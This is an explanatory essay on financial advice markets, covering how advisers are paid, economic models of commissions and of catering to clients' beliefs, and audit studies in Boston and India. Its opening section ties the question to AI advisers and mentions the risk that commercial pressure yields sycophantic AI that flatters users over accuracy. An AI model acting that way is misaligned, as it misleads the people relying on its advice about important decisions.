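# Do Clients Pay for Candid Advice? Evidence from Financial Advisory Markets

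## How financial advice is paid for, and what candid advice would be

Financial advice is a professional's guidance to a particular person about their savings, investments, borrowing or insurance. Some of it is unwelcome because the adviser has good reason to think the client's plan is a mistake. Whether clients will pay for such advice also matters outside finance, because some researchers want artificial intelligence to give it to people who make important decisions. If people will not pay to be contradicted about their own savings, they may not pay an AI adviser to contradict them either.

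The proposal responds to a worry that AI systems are too obedient. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes most cooperative AI systems as rigidly obedient, even where obedience is counterproductive or unsafe. Seth Herd, in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, warns that a powerful AI may faithfully carry out instructions that are foolish or accidentally catastrophic. An AI adviser that challenges its user might catch such mistakes before anyone acts on them. MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, expect AI systems to advise political leaders and chief executives, and think the quality of those leaders' decisions will depend partly on whether the systems push back against reckless ideas. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft instructions for such an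 adviser. The adviser would question how the user has framed the decision, point out likely biases and disagree openly, but would then generally help anyway, since the decision belongs to the user.

It is less clear that users want this. MacAskill and Davidson concede that competition may push companies towards sycophantic AI, models that put agreeing with or flattering their users ahead of accuracy. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber hopes for AI advisers that serve the user's considered interest, but allows that the average user might prefer flattery. People have faced a similar choice in financial advice for decades, with their own money at stake.

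### Who gives the advice, and who pays them

Most savers who take advice get it from bank staff, brokers or independent advisers. Bank staff mainly sell their employer's products, and their promotion may depend on sales targets. Brokers carry out trades and recommend investments along the way. Independent advisers, whom US law calls registered investment advisers, usually give continuing advice on a whole portfolio. Many American firms act as both broker and adviser, and clients may not treat the two very differently. *Financial Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012), a review of the economics of the subject, cites research in which 73% of US retail investors consulted an adviser before buying shares. It also cites a European survey in which 58% of recent buyers of investment products said an adviser had influenced their choice.

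Clients sometimes pay for financial advice directly. More often, at least when Inderst and Ottaviani wrote, they paid through a commission, which the provider of a product pays to the adviser who sells it. The client bears the cost through a sales charge or the product's running expenses. A trail commission continues every year for as long as the client holds the product. In US mutual funds, it takes the form of a "12b-1 fee", which the fund's underwriter collects from the fund and mostly passes on to the adviser. An asset-based fee is a yearly percentage of the money the adviser looks after. Fee-only advisers, as Retirement Researcher's *How Are Financial Advisors Compensated?* (2026) defines them, take payment only from their clients, by the hour, as a flat sum or as a share of assets.

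Commissions have become much less common in the United States. *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025* (Li, 2026) reports that funds with neither a sales charge nor a 12b-1 fee accounted for 92% of gross sales of long-term mutual funds in 2025, up from 46% in 2000. This overstates the change in how people pay advisers, because the figure includes workplace pension plans and people who invest without advice. Still, in a 2024 survey by the research firm Kitces, 92% of advisers used asset-based fees in some way. Hourly fees are rare. Envestnet's *RIA financial planning fees vs. financial advisors*, which uses a 2026 survey of 491 US advisers, reports that 12% of registered investment advisers and 3% of other advisers charge them.

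### One client with $100,000

Suppose a client holds $100,000 in a fund that tracks the whole stock market. Technology shares have just had a very good year, and the client wants to move everything into a technology fund. The adviser has good reason to think the current fund is the better choice, so the candid advice is to change nothing. The example is invented, but the rates are close to real ones.

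| How the adviser earns | Income if the client buys the technology fund | Income from "change nothing" |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 3.50% sales charge | up to $3,500, once | $0 |
| Asset-based fee of 0.96%, adviser already manages the money | $960 a year | $960 a year |
| Asset-based fee of 0.96%, money is still elsewhere | $960 a year | $0 |
| Hourly fee of $300, two hours | $600 | $600 |

The commission rate comes from Capital Group's *Reducing sales charges on Class A, 529-A and ABLE-A shares*, which lists a charge on most of the company's stock funds of 5.75% for accounts below $25,000 and 3.50% for an account of $100,000. The selling firm keeps most of this charge. On the smallest purchases, it receives 5.00 of the 5.75 percentage points, according to Capital Group's *Financial professional compensation*. A broker who talks this client out of the switch therefore loses the firm about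 $3,000, after spending perhaps an hour on the conversation. If the existing fund paid a trail commission of 0.25%, the firm would still collect $250 a year, which would offset only part of the loss.

An asset-based fee is neutral on this question if the adviser already manages the money, but it rewards advisers for gathering assets and keeping them. If the $100,000 is in a former employer's pension plan and should stay there, an adviser who says so earns nothing. The average rate was 0.96% in 2026, according to Envestnet's *Average Financial Planning Retainer Fee Surges 52% Since 2023* (2026). At that rate, if the best use of $40,000 is to pay off an expensive loan, saying so costs the adviser $384 a year.

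The hourly adviser earns $600 whichever answer the client gets. The $300 rate falls between Envestnet's averages of $310 for registered investment advisers and $261 for others. Hourly advisers have some reason to find more questions to look into and to keep clients friendly enough to come back, but no reason to prefer one fund to another.

Clients notice some of these payments more than others. They receive a bill for the $600. The commission is deducted from the investment, leaving $96,500 to go into the fund. Asset-based fees are usually deducted directly from the account, and 79% of the advisers in the Envestnet survey collected fees through the custodian, the firm that holds the client's investments. Inderst and Ottaviani suggest that clients may prefer commissions for a related reason: a direct fee is an immediate and certain loss, while a commission is due only if they buy something.

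A commission is not always the most expensive arrangement. At these rates, the asset-based fee has cost the client more than the commission by the end of the fourth year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, tells investors that they may prefer to pay per transaction if they trade rarely. A client who chooses a commission may therefore just be trying to pay less.

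### What the law asks of the adviser

A duty of suitability requires the adviser to recommend something that fits the client's needs. The product need not be the cheapest or the best available, as Kiplinger's *Fee Or Commission* points out, so a costly technology fund could count as suitable for a young client with a taste for risk. A fiduciary duty is stricter and requires the adviser to act in the client's interest. US brokers have been held to a standard between the two since June 2020, when Regulation Best Interest began to require them to put the customer's interest first whenever they make a recommendation. Schwab's *Broker-Dealers vs. Investment Advisors* stresses that an investment adviser's duty is continuous, while a broker's applies when the broker recommends something. Much candid advice is unprompted, and a broker who has not agreed to monitor an account seems to have no duty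 to call a client who is getting into financial trouble.

### Four common mistakes

The client who wants the technology fund is chasing returns, which means buying what has recently risen and expecting it to keep rising. By then, the price probably already reflects the good news. Panic selling is the equivalent mistake in a falling market. A client whose $100,000 has shrunk to $70,000 needs a 43% gain to recover the loss, and a client who sells at the bottom and stays in cash misses the recovery.

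Holding too much employer stock ties a person's savings to the company that already pays their wages. When Enron collapsed in 2001, many of its employees lost both their jobs and much of their retirement savings.

The fourth mistake concerns fees. Active funds try to beat the market by picking investments, while passive or index funds copy the market at low cost. Li puts the average yearly expense of active stock mutual funds at 0.64%, against 0.05% for index ones. On $100,000, that is $640 against $50 in the first year. If both funds earned 6% a year before costs, the index investor would be about $33,600 ahead after twenty years. Part of the fee gap arises because active funds hold more small-company and foreign shares, which cost more to manage. Some active funds do beat the market, but Schoar and Sun report in *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* that most academic research favours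 passive funds for savers with limited time and expertise.

These mistakes are useful to researchers because it is fairly clear what candid advice would be, even without knowing much about the client. There are exceptions (tax can be a good reason to keep employer stock for a while), but an adviser who encourages any of the four mistakes should be able to give a reason.

### Why an adviser might not be candid

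Suppose the adviser tells the client to go ahead and buy the technology fund. There are three quite different explanations.

One source of bad advice is conflict of interest, where the adviser knows the product is wrong for the client but wants the $3,500 commission. Inderst and Ottaviani show that when the client's alternative is to buy nothing, any commission biases the advice towards selling, because the adviser earns it only if the client buys. Regulators can change how advisers are paid by banning or capping commissions, or they can make advisers disclose them to clients.

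Advisers who cater shape their advice to fit what the client already believes, because clients like to hear that they are right and may leave if they don't. An adviser on an hourly fee can do this as easily as a broker can. Banning commissions would not directly reduce catering and could make it worse, since a fee-only adviser depends entirely on the client's goodwill. A remedy would have to make keeping clients depend less on pleasing them. For example, an employer might pay for the advice, or clients might get a usable record of how an adviser's past recommendations turned out.

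The adviser may also believe that technology shares will keep rising, and may own the same fund. This is sincere error, not fully candid advice, which requires good reason as well as honesty. No change in pay will correct it, because this adviser would give the same advice unpaid. Training, higher entry standards, or using a formula to choose the portfolio might help.

Conflicts of interest, catering to clients' opinions, and sincere error can all lead to the same recommendation. Inderst and Ottaviani cite an undercover audit in Boston in which advisers sometimes amplified clients' misperceptions, but on its own that result is consistent with all three explanations. To separate them, a researcher has to change one thing at a time. If the advice changes when the commission does, a conflict of interest is influencing it. If it changes with the opinion the client voices at the start, the adviser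 is probably catering, though an adviser may also treat that opinion as honest information about the client's tastes. The best place to look for sincere error is in advisers' own portfolios, since people have little reason to mislead themselves for a fee.

### Seeking, recognising, paying and following

Candid advisers also need customers who seek candid advice, recognise it, pay for it and follow it, and the market can fail at any of these steps.

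Many people consult advisers, as the surveys above show, but they may not be seeking candid advice. Someone who asks which technology fund to buy, for example, has already decided the more important question of whether to buy one. Candid advice is also hard to recognise. Inderst and Ottaviani report a survey of about six thousand European buyers of investment products in which more than half thought that financial advisers or a provider's own staff gave completely independent advice. People who believe that have no reason to pay extra for independence. Others may see the difference but still be unwilling to pay $600 to be told to do nothing. Even clients who pay for candid advice and agree with it may not follow it.

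Advice can succeed at one step and fail at another. In an experiment by Schoar and Sun, people gave lower ratings to advice that contradicted their views, yet changed their beliefs more after hearing it. Measuring only the ratings would have understated how well such advice works.

For the same reason, low sales of candid advice do not show which step failed. Hourly fees, for example, may be rare because clients never look for an hourly adviser, see no difference between that adviser and a free one at the bank, or see the difference and refuse to pay for it. Some clients may have paid once, ignored the advice and not gone back. Each explanation calls for a different response, and a ban on commissions, such as Britain's, mainly affects the paying step.

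Hourly advice may also be rare because advisers are reluctant to offer it. Money's *How Much Should You Pay a Financial Advisor?* cites Kitces figures in which planners on asset-based fees earned a median of $350 to $800 per hour of work, compared with $100 to $300 for those who billed by the hour. A gap that large would lead many planners to avoid hourly work even if many clients wanted it, so some clients who don't pay by the hour may never have been offered the option.

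## Economic models of commissions and of telling clients what they believe

If commissions distort advice, an adviser who refuses them should be able to offer clients a better deal and win their business. Inderst and Ottaviani (2010), in *How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, ask why this rarely happens. They answer that clients who overlook the conflict of interest choose the arrangement that looks free, and that even clients who see it may have a good reason to accept some commission. In other economists' models, advisers receive no commissions but still tell clients what the clients already believe.

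These models are useful because they show what each explanation of bad advice predicts, and the predictions differ enough to test, though the models are not evidence about real clients.

### Why advice can look free

Inderst and Ottaviani's model has three players. A provider sells a product, such as the technology fund in the earlier example. A client has to choose between this product and a plainer alternative, which may simply be to buy nothing. An adviser can find out which option suits the client. The product suits only a minority of clients, and nobody knows at the start whether this client is one of them. Events then unfold in five steps:

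1. The provider sets the product's price and offers the adviser a contract, with a fixed payment and a commission on each sale.
2. The adviser decides what fee, if any, to charge the client up front.
3. The adviser puts effort into learning about the client and the product. Nobody else can see how much.
4. The adviser makes a recommendation.
5. The client decides whether to buy.

Either the provider or the adviser can make the fixed payment, so it only determines how they split their joint profit, while the commission affects the advice. The adviser also loses something if the client ends up with the wrong option, perhaps through a fine, lost business or a bad conscience.

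Let t be the commission, w the cost to the adviser of a bad match, and q the adviser's estimate of the probability that the product suits the client. Recommending the product earns t, at an expected cost of (1 − q)w. Recommending the alternative earns no commission, at an expected cost of qw. The adviser therefore recommends the product whenever

q ≥ 1/2 − t/(2w).

Without a commission, the threshold is 50% and the advice is unbiased. If the commission is $3,500 and a bad match costs the adviser $5,000, the threshold falls to 15%. If a bad match costs the adviser no more than the commission, the adviser recommends the fund to everyone and has no reason to learn anything about the client.

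Naive clients think the adviser cares only about suitability, so they expect a threshold of one half whatever the commission and underestimate how often the adviser will tell them to buy. Suppose a client thinks there is a 30% chance of being told to buy, when the commission has actually raised it to 70%. If the provider adds $100 to the product's price, the client counts this as an expected cost of $30, and the adviser has to cut the up-front fee by $30 to keep the client. But the provider and the adviser collect the extra $100 in 70% of cases, so they gain an average of $40 after the fee cut. They can keep profiting this way until the fee reaches zero. It cannot go lower, because an adviser who paid people to come in would attract many people with no intention of buying.

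Naive clients therefore pay for advice through the product they buy instead of through a separate bill. At least when advisers care little about suitability, these clients end up worse off than they would be without an adviser. Their mistake is a failure of recognition, but it would look like a refusal to pay an hourly fee.

A ban on commissions helps naive clients. The adviser's threshold returns to one half, as they expected, and they pay a visible fee for advice that is worth the money. They still do no better than they would on their own, because the model has only one provider, and the provider and the adviser keep the whole value of the advice. Disclosure also helps naive clients if it makes them wary. Inderst and Ottaviani assume that it does, though they also cite laboratory experiments in which many people followed advice too readily even when they knew the adviser's incentives.

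### When the adviser has something to learn

Wary clients cannot see the commission either, but they infer it from the product's price and allow for its effect on the advice. The provider and the adviser cannot exploit these clients, so they do best by making the advice as valuable as possible and charging for it. They still set the commission above zero, because the adviser has to make an effort that nobody can check.

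Suppose the technology fund suits 30% of clients. Without a commission, the adviser will recommend it only if further inquiry raises that estimate above 50%. If this is unlikely, the inquiry is mostly wasted, and the adviser can safely tell the client to stay where they are. A commission of $2,000, with the same $5,000 cost of a bad match, lowers the threshold to 30%. The adviser's incentive to learn is then strongest, because they start out undecided and almost anything they learn will determine the recommendation.

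The commission also biases the advice, but a small commission does little harm, because a client for whom the fund has a 49% chance of being the right choice loses almost nothing by buying it. The best commission for wary clients therefore lies between zero and $2,000. In Inderst and Ottaviani's numerical example, it rises as the product becomes more specialised.

If a regulator bans commissions, the adviser learns less and fewer wary clients end up with the option that suits them. Clients do not lose money in the model, because the provider and the adviser were already keeping the whole value of good advice and so bear the whole loss. If clients kept some of that value, they would presumably share the loss.

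This objection to bans matters more when the adviser has more to find out. In a version of Inderst and Ottaviani's model where the quality of the adviser's information is fixed, a ban does not harm wary clients. The four common mistakes described earlier are close to this case, since an adviser can spot them without much research. The objection is stronger for a complicated mortgage or pension transfer.

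Bar-Isaac (2009), in conference slides on *How (Not) to Pay for Advice*, points out that no contract in the model gets everything right because the commission is the only lever and it affects both the recommendation and the effort. Bar-Isaac also suggests another kind of naivety, in which clients do not know they could have had better advice and so never complain. Teaching them to complain would raise w, the adviser's cost of a bad match, and so reduce the bias even if commissions stayed.

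Real markets contain both wary and naive clients. If advisers care little about suitability and have to make everyone the same offer, wary clients protect naive ones, because an offer that everyone accepts has to satisfy the wary clients too. This protection disappears once clients can choose between contracts. Naive clients then choose a contract with no fee and a high product price, while wary clients pay a fee and get a lower price. On this account, hourly fees are rare because few clients are wary.

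### Rival providers

With one provider, any commission pushes the adviser towards a sale. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, consider two providers, A and B, that compete for the same adviser's recommendation. The adviser now recommends A whenever

q ≥ 1/2 − (t_A − t_B)/(2w),

so only the difference between the two commissions matters. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* (2011) gives the example of two firms that pay the same commission: the adviser treats their products equally whether the amount is $1,000 or $10,000.

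When two firms compete, the one with lower costs has a larger margin and pays the larger commission. This steers more clients to the product that costs less to supply, which can be a good thing. Disclosure reduces both firms' commissions but cuts the low-cost firm's by more, so that firm loses market share. A cap on commissions can have the same effect. Disclosure helps if advisers care little about suitability, because the low-cost firm then sells too much when commissions are hidden. If advisers care a lot, that firm already sells too little, and disclosure reduces its sales further. Disclosure also gives advisers less reason to invest in training, because they receive less of what clients will pay for better advice through commissions.

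This defence of commissions is weaker than it may seem, at least for candid advice. In the main version of the model, the adviser always prefers selling one of the two products to selling neither. The firms compete over which product the client buys, so even if their commissions cancel out, a client who should change nothing gets no help. The firm with lower costs also doesn't necessarily charge the client less. Each firm in the model charges as much as the client will pay, so a firm with lower costs has more left to spend on commissions. An index fund, by contrast, charges low fees, which leave its provider almost nothing to pay advisers.

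### Trust and the price of advice

Clients in both of these models arrive without opinions and follow the advice they get, so the adviser has no opinions to cater to. *Money Doctors* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2015) studies clients who may hold mistaken opinions. It also leaves out commissions. Its managers, who represent both advisers and fund companies, charge clients openly through an asset-based fee.

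The authors think many people are too anxious to take financial risks alone and hire someone they trust, much as patients rely on a family doctor. In the model, this trust does not come from past returns. It comes from personal contact, familiarity, advertising and the opinions of friends, and it makes a given risk feel smaller. Four quantities matter:

- R, the risk premium, is the return that a risky investment should earn on average above a safe one such as a bank account.
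- σ is the variance of that return, a measure of its risk. (Many other authors use σ for the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.)
- a is the anxiety a client feels about risk when investing with the manager they trust most.
- θ, the dispersion of trust, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, every client trusts the two managers equally. At 1, clients range from those who find the managers interchangeable to those who would never invest with their less trusted one.

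A client who pays the trusted manager a fee of f puts a share (R − f)/(aσ) of their wealth into the risky investment and gets a benefit worth (R − f)²/(2aσ). With the less trusted manager, the benefit at the same fee is a fraction τ of this, where τ is uniformly distributed across clients between 1 − θ and 1. If the trusted manager charges f_A and the less trusted manager charges f_B, the client stays with the trusted manager as long as τ(R − f_B)² is no greater than (R − f_A)².

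Now suppose both managers charge f, and one considers charging slightly more. The manager earns more on each dollar, which raises profit at a proportional rate of 1/f. Each client invests less, which lowers it at a rate of 1/(R − f). Some clients also leave, which lowers it at a rate of 2/(θ(R − f)), so the loss is greater when trust is more even. In equilibrium, the gain equals the losses:

1/f = 1/(R − f) + 2/(θ(R − f)).

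Multiplying through by θf(R − f) gives θ(R − f) = (θ + 2)f, and therefore

f = (θ/(1 + θ)) · R/2.

If clients trust both managers equally, competition drives the fee to zero. At θ = 1, managers keep a quarter of the risk premium. The level of anxiety, a, does not affect the fee, because managers can charge only for being more reassuring than their rival. After fees, clients earn less than the market does, but they are still better off than they would be alone, when they would leave everything in the bank.

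### What inflated beliefs are worth

Clients decide on the basis of the return they believe in. If they are wrong, the same formula holds with the believed premium, Rₑ, in place of the true one:

f = (θ/(1 + θ)) · Rₑ/2.

The amount they invest also rises in proportion to Rₑ. Profit is the fee multiplied by the amount invested, so the believed premium counts twice. For a manager who offers two products, profit is proportional to

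½ · Σ(Rₑ²/σ),

where the sum covers both products. If clients come to expect twice as much from a product, the manager earns four times as much from it.

Suppose a manager offers a technology fund that has recently soared and a dull fund that has not. Let θ = 1, and let both funds' returns have a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20%). The true expected return above the safe return is 4% for the technology fund and 6% for the dull fund, but clients believe it is 8% for the technology fund and 4% for the dull fund.

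| | Technology fund | Dull fund |
|---|---|---|
| True premium | 4% | 6% |
| Premium clients believe in | 8% | 4% |
| Fee if clients knew the truth | 1% | 1.5% |
| Fee given what they believe | 2% | 1% |
| Share of risky investments if clients knew the truth | 40% | 60% |
| Share given what they believe | 67% | 33% |

The profit measure is ½ × (0.04² + 0.06²)/0.04 = 0.065 with true beliefs. It is ½ × (0.08² + 0.04²)/0.04 = 0.100 with mistaken beliefs, about 54% higher. Clients expect to earn 5.0% above the safe return, after fees, on the money they put at risk. They actually earn 3.0%, and would have earned 3.9% if they had known the truth.

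Managers could protect their clients by selling only the correct 40:60 mix. But clients would expect less from the mix than from the technology fund, and if both managers sold only the mix, their profits would be about a quarter lower. So they offer the two funds separately and let clients choose. Gennaioli and colleagues see this as one reason fund companies offer so many specialised products.

Managers profit here from clients' excessive optimism, not from their errors in general. If clients mixed up the two funds, expecting 6% from technology and 4% from the dull one, managers would earn exactly what they earn from well-informed clients. If clients were too pessimistic and expected 2% and 4%, profit would be more than 60% lower than with true beliefs, and managers would gain by correcting them. So an adviser on an asset-based fee has good reason to be candid with a client who wants to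 sell in a panic, and much less reason with one who wants to buy what has just gone up. Charging the same percentage on every product would weaken the incentive to leave optimism uncorrected but not remove it, since optimistic clients would still invest more.

### Whether being right pays in the end

Gennaioli and colleagues add a second period to their model to examine whether catering hurts managers when the technology fund disappoints. Managers now choose the portfolio themselves, and a new generation of clients uses the returns to judge each manager's skill before deciding where to invest.

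These clients compare the return a manager earned with the return they expected, and attribute a fraction v/(v + η) of the difference to skill, where v is the variance of skill across managers and η is the variance of luck. If the two variances are equal, clients attribute half of any surprise to skill. A manager who bought technology earns 4% on average where clients expected 8%, so they lower their estimate of that manager's skill by two percentage points. A manager who bought the dull fund earns 6% where they expected 4%, so they raise their estimate by one point.

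If clients trust both managers equally, first-period fees are zero whatever the managers buy. Catering then earns nothing, and managers can make money later only by building a good record, so there is no equilibrium in which both cater. If instead every client is too attached to their own manager to ever switch, clients still invest less after bad returns because they think the manager less able, but they don't move to the rival. Both managers then cater if they are impatient enough, or if luck matters enough relative to skill.

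The model gives a simple condition for when managers cater to clients' beliefs, provided clients overrate one fund by as much as they underrate the other. For example, the true premiums might still be 4% and 6% while clients believe they are 7% and 3%. If skill and luck have equal variance, managers cater only if a dollar of profit next period is worth less than about 71 cents to them now. If luck has four times the variance of skill, they cater however patient they are.

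The authors could not solve the model in general for degrees of trust between these extremes, although a simplified version gives similar results. They also assume that clients learn nothing from what a manager chooses to buy, and that managers do not argue with them. But people in Schoar and Sun's experiment did change their beliefs after hearing advice they disliked. A persuasive manager could therefore tell clients the truth without losing them, so candour may be less risky than the model implies. It would still reduce the manager's income, since managers in the example above earn 35% less from clients who know the truth than from clients who believe in 8% and 4%.

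### Judged by agreement

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, finds a similar problem inside firms. In the basic model, as explained in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men*, a boss wants a worker to estimate something, such as the best setting for a design, and nobody will ever learn the true answer. The boss has a rough estimate and can reward the worker only for coming close to it. This encourages effort, because both estimates tend to be near the truth. But a worker who can guess the boss's estimate does better by moving the report toward it. Prendergast shows that a firm may therefore prefer to do without incentive pay and accept less effort in return for more honesty.

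Clients of financial advisers are often in the boss's position, because it may take decades to find out whether keeping an index fund was right. In the meantime, they may judge the adviser by whether the advice sounds sensible, which depends partly on whether they already agreed with it.

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. A large firm might be able to write such a contract, but a retail client probably could not. The post *Why Yes Men* objects instead that bosses who wanted honest estimates would hide their own opinions until the report was in, yet bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. It suggests that these bosses want agreement for its own sake, perhaps because it makes them look competent to their own superiors. Some clients who start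 by saying what they want to buy may also mainly want reassurance.

An adviser can cater to a client even when the two want almost the same thing. In *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013), their interests differ only in that the adviser ignores what the client would gain by rejecting every option. If rejecting them all is moderately attractive to the client, the adviser leans towards whichever option will look best once recommended, so that the client will accept something. The adviser does this even when another option would be better for both of them.

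### What should change when commissions go

A client who buys a fashionable fund with a high commission fits all of these models. The models' predictions differ when either the commission or the client's beliefs change.

| What changes | If commissions drive bad advice | If catering drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Commissions end | Products that paid the most lose sales | Clients go on buying what has recently risen |
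| Commissions end | Up-front fees appear, and clients pay them | Little changes, since clients already pay openly |
| The client voices a different opinion | The advice stays the same | The advice moves towards the opinion |
| The adviser cannot tell what the client thinks | The advice stays the same | The advice becomes more candid |
| Clients turn too pessimistic | Advisers still push the products that pay most | Advisers on asset-based fees correct them |

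In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, the effects of banning commissions also depend on whether clients are naive or wary. Naive clients should get more suitable products and better value, whereas advisers to wary clients should learn less about specialised products and recommend them less accurately. Neither kind of client would go without advice, because clients in the model will pay a fee up to what they think the advice is worth. If many people give up advice once they see the price, as critics of Britain's ban feared, naivety about commissions cannot be the whole explanation.

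The advisers in *Money Doctors* know which fund is better, and those in Inderst and Ottaviani's model can find out if they make the effort. Neither model covers advisers who sincerely believe in the technology fund. Such advisers, unlike those who cater to clients, would recommend it even to clients who had never shown interest in it.

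## Audit studies of what advisers say

Researchers can test some of these predictions with an audit study, in which trained people pose as clients and record what advisers tell them. The researchers choose what each client appears to own and believe. If they assign these profiles at random, any consistent difference in the advice comes from the profiles rather than from other traits of people who really hold such portfolios.

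Audits mainly show whether candid advice is available. Auditors seek advice because it is their job, don't pay for it, and never follow it, so their behavior doesn't show what clients would do. Audits provide a little evidence on whether people can recognize candid advice, because some researchers asked the auditors afterwards what they thought of the adviser.

### 284 visits in Boston

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, sent auditors on 284 visits to advisers in the Boston area between April and August 2008. Ordinary savers could reach these advisers through a bank, a brokerage or an advisory firm. Half the auditors were in their thirties and half were in their early fifties. They told advisers they had roughly $50,000 or $100,000 in retirement savings outside their workplace plan. The auditors had brief training in personal finance and filled in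 a questionnaire within 24 hours of each visit.

Each auditor presented one of four portfolios. The behavioural-science organisation ideas42, which worked on the audit, sorts these portfolios in its brief *Redefining “Suitable” Financial Advice* (2018) by who gains if the adviser leaves the client's plan alone. The table shows the same incentives as a choice for the adviser.

| What the auditor presented | Best for the client | Best for the adviser's income |
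|---|---|---|
| 30% in a sector that did well last year, and a wish for more like it | Stop chasing returns | Help the client buy more |
| 30% in the employer's stock | Sell most of it | Sell it and buy something else |
| Diversified, low-fee index funds | Change nothing | Sell them and buy something else |
| Cash, and no particular opinion | Invest | Invest |

Advisers recommended active funds in 142 visits and index funds in 21. In about 30% of visits, they refused to give any specific advice until the client had moved the money to their firm. They have a commercial reason to refuse, since a client can take free advice and carry it out elsewhere. But this policy makes clients choose an adviser before hearing any advice, and it prevents the adviser from ever telling them to leave their money where it is.

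Advisers' responses depended heavily on the client's portfolio. In a 2025 presentation, Schoar, who co-wrote the audit study, uses 204 of the visits to compare clients who held employer stock or index funds with clients who were chasing returns. Advisers were 17 percentage points less likely to encourage clients with employer stock to buy more of it, and 28 points less likely to encourage index investors to carry on. They were also 40 points more likely to discourage index investors. They were only 11 points more likely to discourage clients with employer stock, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

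Advisers pushed back most against the portfolio that most finance textbooks would endorse, and they would have earned money by replacing it, as we would expect if they had a conflict of interest. They were also least critical of clients who chased returns, a mistake that was profitable for advisers.

Employer stock is the more revealing case because an adviser who talks a client out of it both helps the client and earns a fee on whatever replaces it. An adviser who cared only about commissions should therefore argue against employer stock about as readily as against index funds, yet the advisers often held back. Mullainathan and colleagues interpret this as catering, meaning that advisers would rather give up some income than begin by contradicting a new client.

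The estimates by account size fit this reading only loosely. Advisers were 30 percentage points more likely to discourage employer stock than return chasing when the client had about $50,000, but only about 6 points more likely when the client had about $100,000. Perhaps they were more careful not to offend the more valuable clients. But each estimate is based on only about a hundred visits, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

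A bigger problem for the catering explanation is that the index investors also had a strategy, and advisers contradicted them more than anyone. Some contradictions may be easier for clients to accept than others, since most people would rather hear that they could beat the market than that their employer might fail. The advisers may also have sincerely believed in active funds and seen little harm in owning shares of a good company. The audit can't rule this out, though a look at advisers' own portfolios could.

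### Would the auditors go back?

Auditors said they would return to the adviser with their own money after 200 of the 284 visits. Advisers recommended index funds in only 21 visits, so auditors said they would return after at least 179 of the 263 visits (68%) in which the adviser did not recommend them.

Advice that most finance researchers would call poor therefore did not put many people off, even those with some recent training. This suggests that clients may not recognize bad advice, but it doesn't show that they prefer it. The auditors had very little candid advice to compare it with, risked nothing by saying yes, and may have been rating the adviser's manner. Some of the 263 visits may also have produced good advice, for example when an adviser told a client to sell employer stock without mentioning index funds. A proper test needs similar people to hear and rate both candid and catering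 advice, roughly as in Schoar and Sun's later experiment.

### A larger sample, and the complaint about salespeople

The audit later grew to 456 visits in Boston and New York. The main results barely changed:

| | Boston, 2008 (284 visits) | Boston and New York (456 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser recommended active funds | 50% | 50% |
| Adviser recommended index funds | 7% | 10% |
| Auditor would return with own money | 70% | 70% |

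In the larger sample, advisers suggested changing the client's current strategy in 67% of visits and encouraged more of it in 13%. They brought up fees without prompting in 60% of visits, but advisers who mentioned fees usually played them down, according to *Middle Class Economics Forum* (Schoar 2015), a statement about the Boston visits to a policy forum in Washington.

One objection from within the financial planning profession is that the original study mistook salespeople for advisers. On this view, hardly anyone in the sample worked for a registered investment adviser. They were bank and brokerage staff, and some may have had nothing but a business card to support the title "financial adviser". The researchers had left out independent, hourly and asset-based advisers as too expensive for small savers, and they didn't control for whether anyone held a planning qualification. The objection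 also extends to the cost of the recommended funds. A fund sold by a broker may be more expensive partly because its fees pay for the broker's advice, so not all of the price difference between that fund and an index fund is waste.

In a 2015 statement, Schoar described fiduciary advisers as less likely to move people out of index funds or to reinforce their mistaken beliefs. In a 2025 presentation, she reports that the biases were stronger among brokers than among advisers with a fiduciary duty. Because the results differ by type of adviser, the 2008 averages should not be generalized to the whole profession.

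Neither account gives the size of the difference, so fiduciary advisers might have been nearly candid or only slightly less biased than the brokers. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the legal duty, because fiduciary advisers tend to differ from brokers in how they are paid, and probably in their training and clients. It also doesn't show how hourly planners would have done.

The objection is also not very reassuring for candid advisers, because the people in the audit presented themselves as financial advisers and are the ones a saver with $50,000 is likely to meet. If such clients can't tell a salesperson from an adviser, the market is failing at the step where clients have to recognise candid advice. Schoar similarly argues that when many clients know little about finance, honest advisers may lose business to rivals who exaggerate what their products can do.

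### Life insurance agents in India

In the American audit, the auditors who held employer stock also seemed to like it, so it is hard to tell whether the adviser was responding to the client's portfolio or the client's opinion. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, varied the two separately in visits to life insurance agents in India.

Their auditors asked about two products. Term insurance pays out only if the customer dies within a fixed period. Whole life insurance also builds up savings, but it costs much more and pays the agent far more. It was a bad buy for most people in India, because term insurance combined with an ordinary savings account could provide over six times as much value. In sixty pilot visits, the auditors described needs that term insurance would meet, but agents recommended it only 9% of the time.

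In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each auditor a need and an opinion. Some described circumstances that called for term insurance, while others said they had trouble committing to saving, which can make a whole life policy sensible. Separately, some began by saying they favoured term insurance and others whole life. Agents responded about equally to the need and the opinion, although an agent who cared only about suitability would have considered only the need.

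This remained true even when the more suitable product paid the higher commission, so the agent would have earned more by correcting the client. The same puzzle arose with employer stock in Boston, but here the opinions were randomly assigned, which makes catering a much more convincing explanation. A stated opinion might indicate the client's tastes, but it hardly deserved as much weight as the facts about the client's needs.

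Catering to clients' beliefs did not always hurt them. Agents were more likely to recommend term insurance to clients who needed it and asked for it, because they were going along with a correct belief. But the people who most need correcting get the least help. In another experiment, clients who seemed to know less about insurance were more likely to receive the wrong recommendation.

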